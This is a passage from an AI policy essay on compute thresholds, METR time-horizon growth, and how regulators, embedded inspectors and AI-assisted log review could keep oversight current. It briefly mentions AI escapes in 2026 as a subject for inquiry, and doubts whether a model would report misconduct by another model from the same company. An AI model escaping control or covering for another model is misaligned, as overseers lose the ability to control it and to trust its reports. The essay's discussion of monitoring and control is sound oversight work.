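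That advice soon became relevant. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reported a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training.

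The disclosure weakens a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in two ways. First, California requires a report with each new frontier model, and a model that advances the frontier with less computation may not legally count as a frontier model. Anthropic would probably still have the law's other duties, because a company of its size is covered if it has a single model above the threshold. Second, the threshold was a stand-in for danger, and developers are learning to get the same abilities from less computation. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, guesses that new methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as effective. If so, a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would now take about 10²⁶.

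Nesov points out, however, that Anthropic's largest models, Fable and Mythos, may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan himself considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A threshold can still identify the largest projects, although it no longer reliably identifies the most capable models.

A lower compute threshold can cover too many companies. A draft bill from Anthropic set it at 10²⁵ operations, and David Sacks objected in October that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days after Sacks's latest remarks suggests that the gap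 is less than tenfold for most Claude models. Sacks is still right that a fixed threshold will cover more companies, including smaller ones, as computing gets cheaper. A minimum revenue, like the $500 million in California's law, protects small companies but also exempts any that build something dangerous.

Regulators could instead base limits on a measurement of the model. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea and has published Anthropic's figures, but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training,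 in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

The disclosure also matters for international agreements. Some proposals would let countries share research openly while inspectors watched every computing cluster large enough to exploit it. If smaller clusters are enough, inspectors have more places to watch and a secret project is easier to hide. Nesov replies that whether smaller clusters are enough depends on how much computation the most dangerous abilities need, which outsiders do not know.

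### How far AI could move during an inquiry

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If it kept doing so, a delay of *t* months would multiply it by

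2^(*t*/3.6).

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a doubling time of seven months, METR's earlier estimate for 2019 to 2025.

| Delay | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church Committee, from creation to final report | 15 | 4.2 | 18-fold | 4-fold |
| Wait before most duties apply under one current bill | 18 | 5 | 32-fold | 6-fold |
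| First revision of the recombinant DNA guidelines | 30 | 8.3 | 320-fold | 20-fold |
| From Hersh's story to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | 46 | 12.8 | 7,000-fold | 95-fold |

METR's longest estimate for a public model in November was 27 hours. Eighteen times 27 hours is about twelve weeks of full-time work, and seven thousand times 27 hours is roughly ninety years. No tester could time a person on a task that takes ninety years.

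These figures illustrate the problem of delay and are not forecasts. The gap between the last two columns shows how much depends on the doubling time, which has changed before. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By August, according to Fist and colleagues, Epoch's benchmarks showed no further recent speed-up, although Anthropic's own did. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered a scenario in which the time horizon doubled every month after the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. At that rate, it would have grown from 87 hours to more than five years of work by the end of 2026. The article treated this as unlikely, and METR later measured a doubling time more than three times as long.

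The measurements are also uncertain. METR (2026) reported in January that the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, even after METR had improved the tests. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. The trend also depended somewhat on which tasks METR included.

It is also hard to translate a longer time horizon into danger. The newsletter Understanding AI calculates that GPT-5, with a time horizon of about three hours, could do tasks 5,400 times "harder" than GPT-2, with a time horizon of two seconds. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to this kind of comparison because no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A time horizon 32 times as long does not make a model 32 times as capable or as dangerous. The tasks are mostly in software, and a model that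 succeeds half the time may be useless for some attacks and good enough for others.

The calculation does not count against an inquiry into past events. The Church Committee could take fifteen months because the CIA's files from the 1950s were as informative in 1976 as in 1975. A committee investigating the AI escapes of 2026 could still find out who knew about them and what the companies did. Delay does more damage to rules that describe particular models, tests or amounts of computation, because even at the slower rate, an eighteen-month wait could leave them describing models that the leading companies no longer use.

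### Keeping the rules current

The simplest remedy is to put lasting powers in the statute and let a regulator set the numbers and test methods. A right to enter a company, read its records and test its models does not become outdated when the models improve. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computation threshold itself. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

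A power to revise rules is useful only if the regulator can use it quickly. Ordinary federal rule-making requires a proposal, public comments and a response to them, which often takes more than a year, and companies can then sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress would therefore need to explicitly allow the regulator to change a threshold, and might let it issue temporary rules while it collects comments. Quick powers are also easier to misuse. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and allowing an early court appeal could limit misuse, and would take less time than a full rule-making before every change.

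Fist and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what should happen if a danger appears. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. This avoids arguing about whether to slow down before anyone knows that it is necessary. But someone would have to notice when a company passed a threshold, so the problem of access remains.

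Embedded inspectors could notice changes sooner. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and it limits how long each can stay at one site so that they do not grow too close to the operator. An inspector inside an AI company could see a new model, or a change in how staff use it, within days. Anthropic's plan would be a start, but it is voluntary, so the company could end it, and the evaluators might face the same redactions as METR. Inspectors with a statutory right of access could confidentially send the full evidence to a regulator or a congressional committee. The public would then have to trust the overseers, as it does with the intelligence committees.

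Sunset clauses need more care in AI law than in surveillance law. The intelligence agencies wanted Congress to renew Section 702, so its expiry date gave reformers leverage. AI companies would often welcome the lapse of a regulator's powers, so an expiry date on those powers would strengthen the companies' position. Congress could instead set expiry dates on approvals to sell models. If an approval lasted six months, or until the company made a major change to the model, the company would have to submit new evidence to keep selling it. At the current rate of growth measured by METR, the leading models' time horizon would slightly more than triple in six months.

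Inspectors could also use AI models to search millions of log entries for signs that an agent had broken a rule, a job too large for any human staff. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety for about as long as two human researchers and achieved a 97 per cent improvement, against the humans' 23 per cent. This is encouraging for research whose results people can measure, but it is weaker evidence that a model will report misconduct by another model, especially one from the same company with the same blind spots. Inspectors could test the reviewing model by planting known violations in the logs and counting how many it finds, much as Congress's audit office once sent review boards a fake surgical product.

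### Who would do the inspecting

Britain's institute has shown that governments can hire some of the people they need. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, well above normal civil service pay. The standard American federal pay scale ends just below $200,000, while leading AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times as much. Congress can create exceptions to the scale, but it is unlikely to match what the companies pay. Public bodies have to attract people by offering access, influence and the chance to return to research afterwards.

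In August, when the American testing centre was still called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Fist and colleagues recommended giving it at least $84 million a year and a direct role in advising senior officials. That amount is more than eight times what Congress currently gives the centre and about what the British institute receives, but it is small compared with the cost of the systems the centre would inspect. Some of the work doesn't require a huge number of experts. METR's November update, the source of the 3.6-month figure, lists eleven contributors.

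Continuous inspection of several companies would take more staff than occasional testing, and a government could borrow some of the staff. American universities and nonprofit organisations can already lend employees to federal agencies for a few years. Independent evaluators can do part of the testing, provided the regulator assigns them to companies and controls their fees, so that a company cannot replace a strict evaluator.

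Keeping good people may be harder than finding them. The American centre lost two directors in 2026, the first partly because he had worked for Anthropic. Most people who understand the newest models well have worked for the companies that build them, so a government that treats such experience as disloyalty will have few candidates. There is also a risk that inspectors will favour a company they expect to return to. Rules on shareholdings and a waiting period before inspectors can join a company they have examined would reduce that risk, but a long waiting period would put off some of the best applicants.
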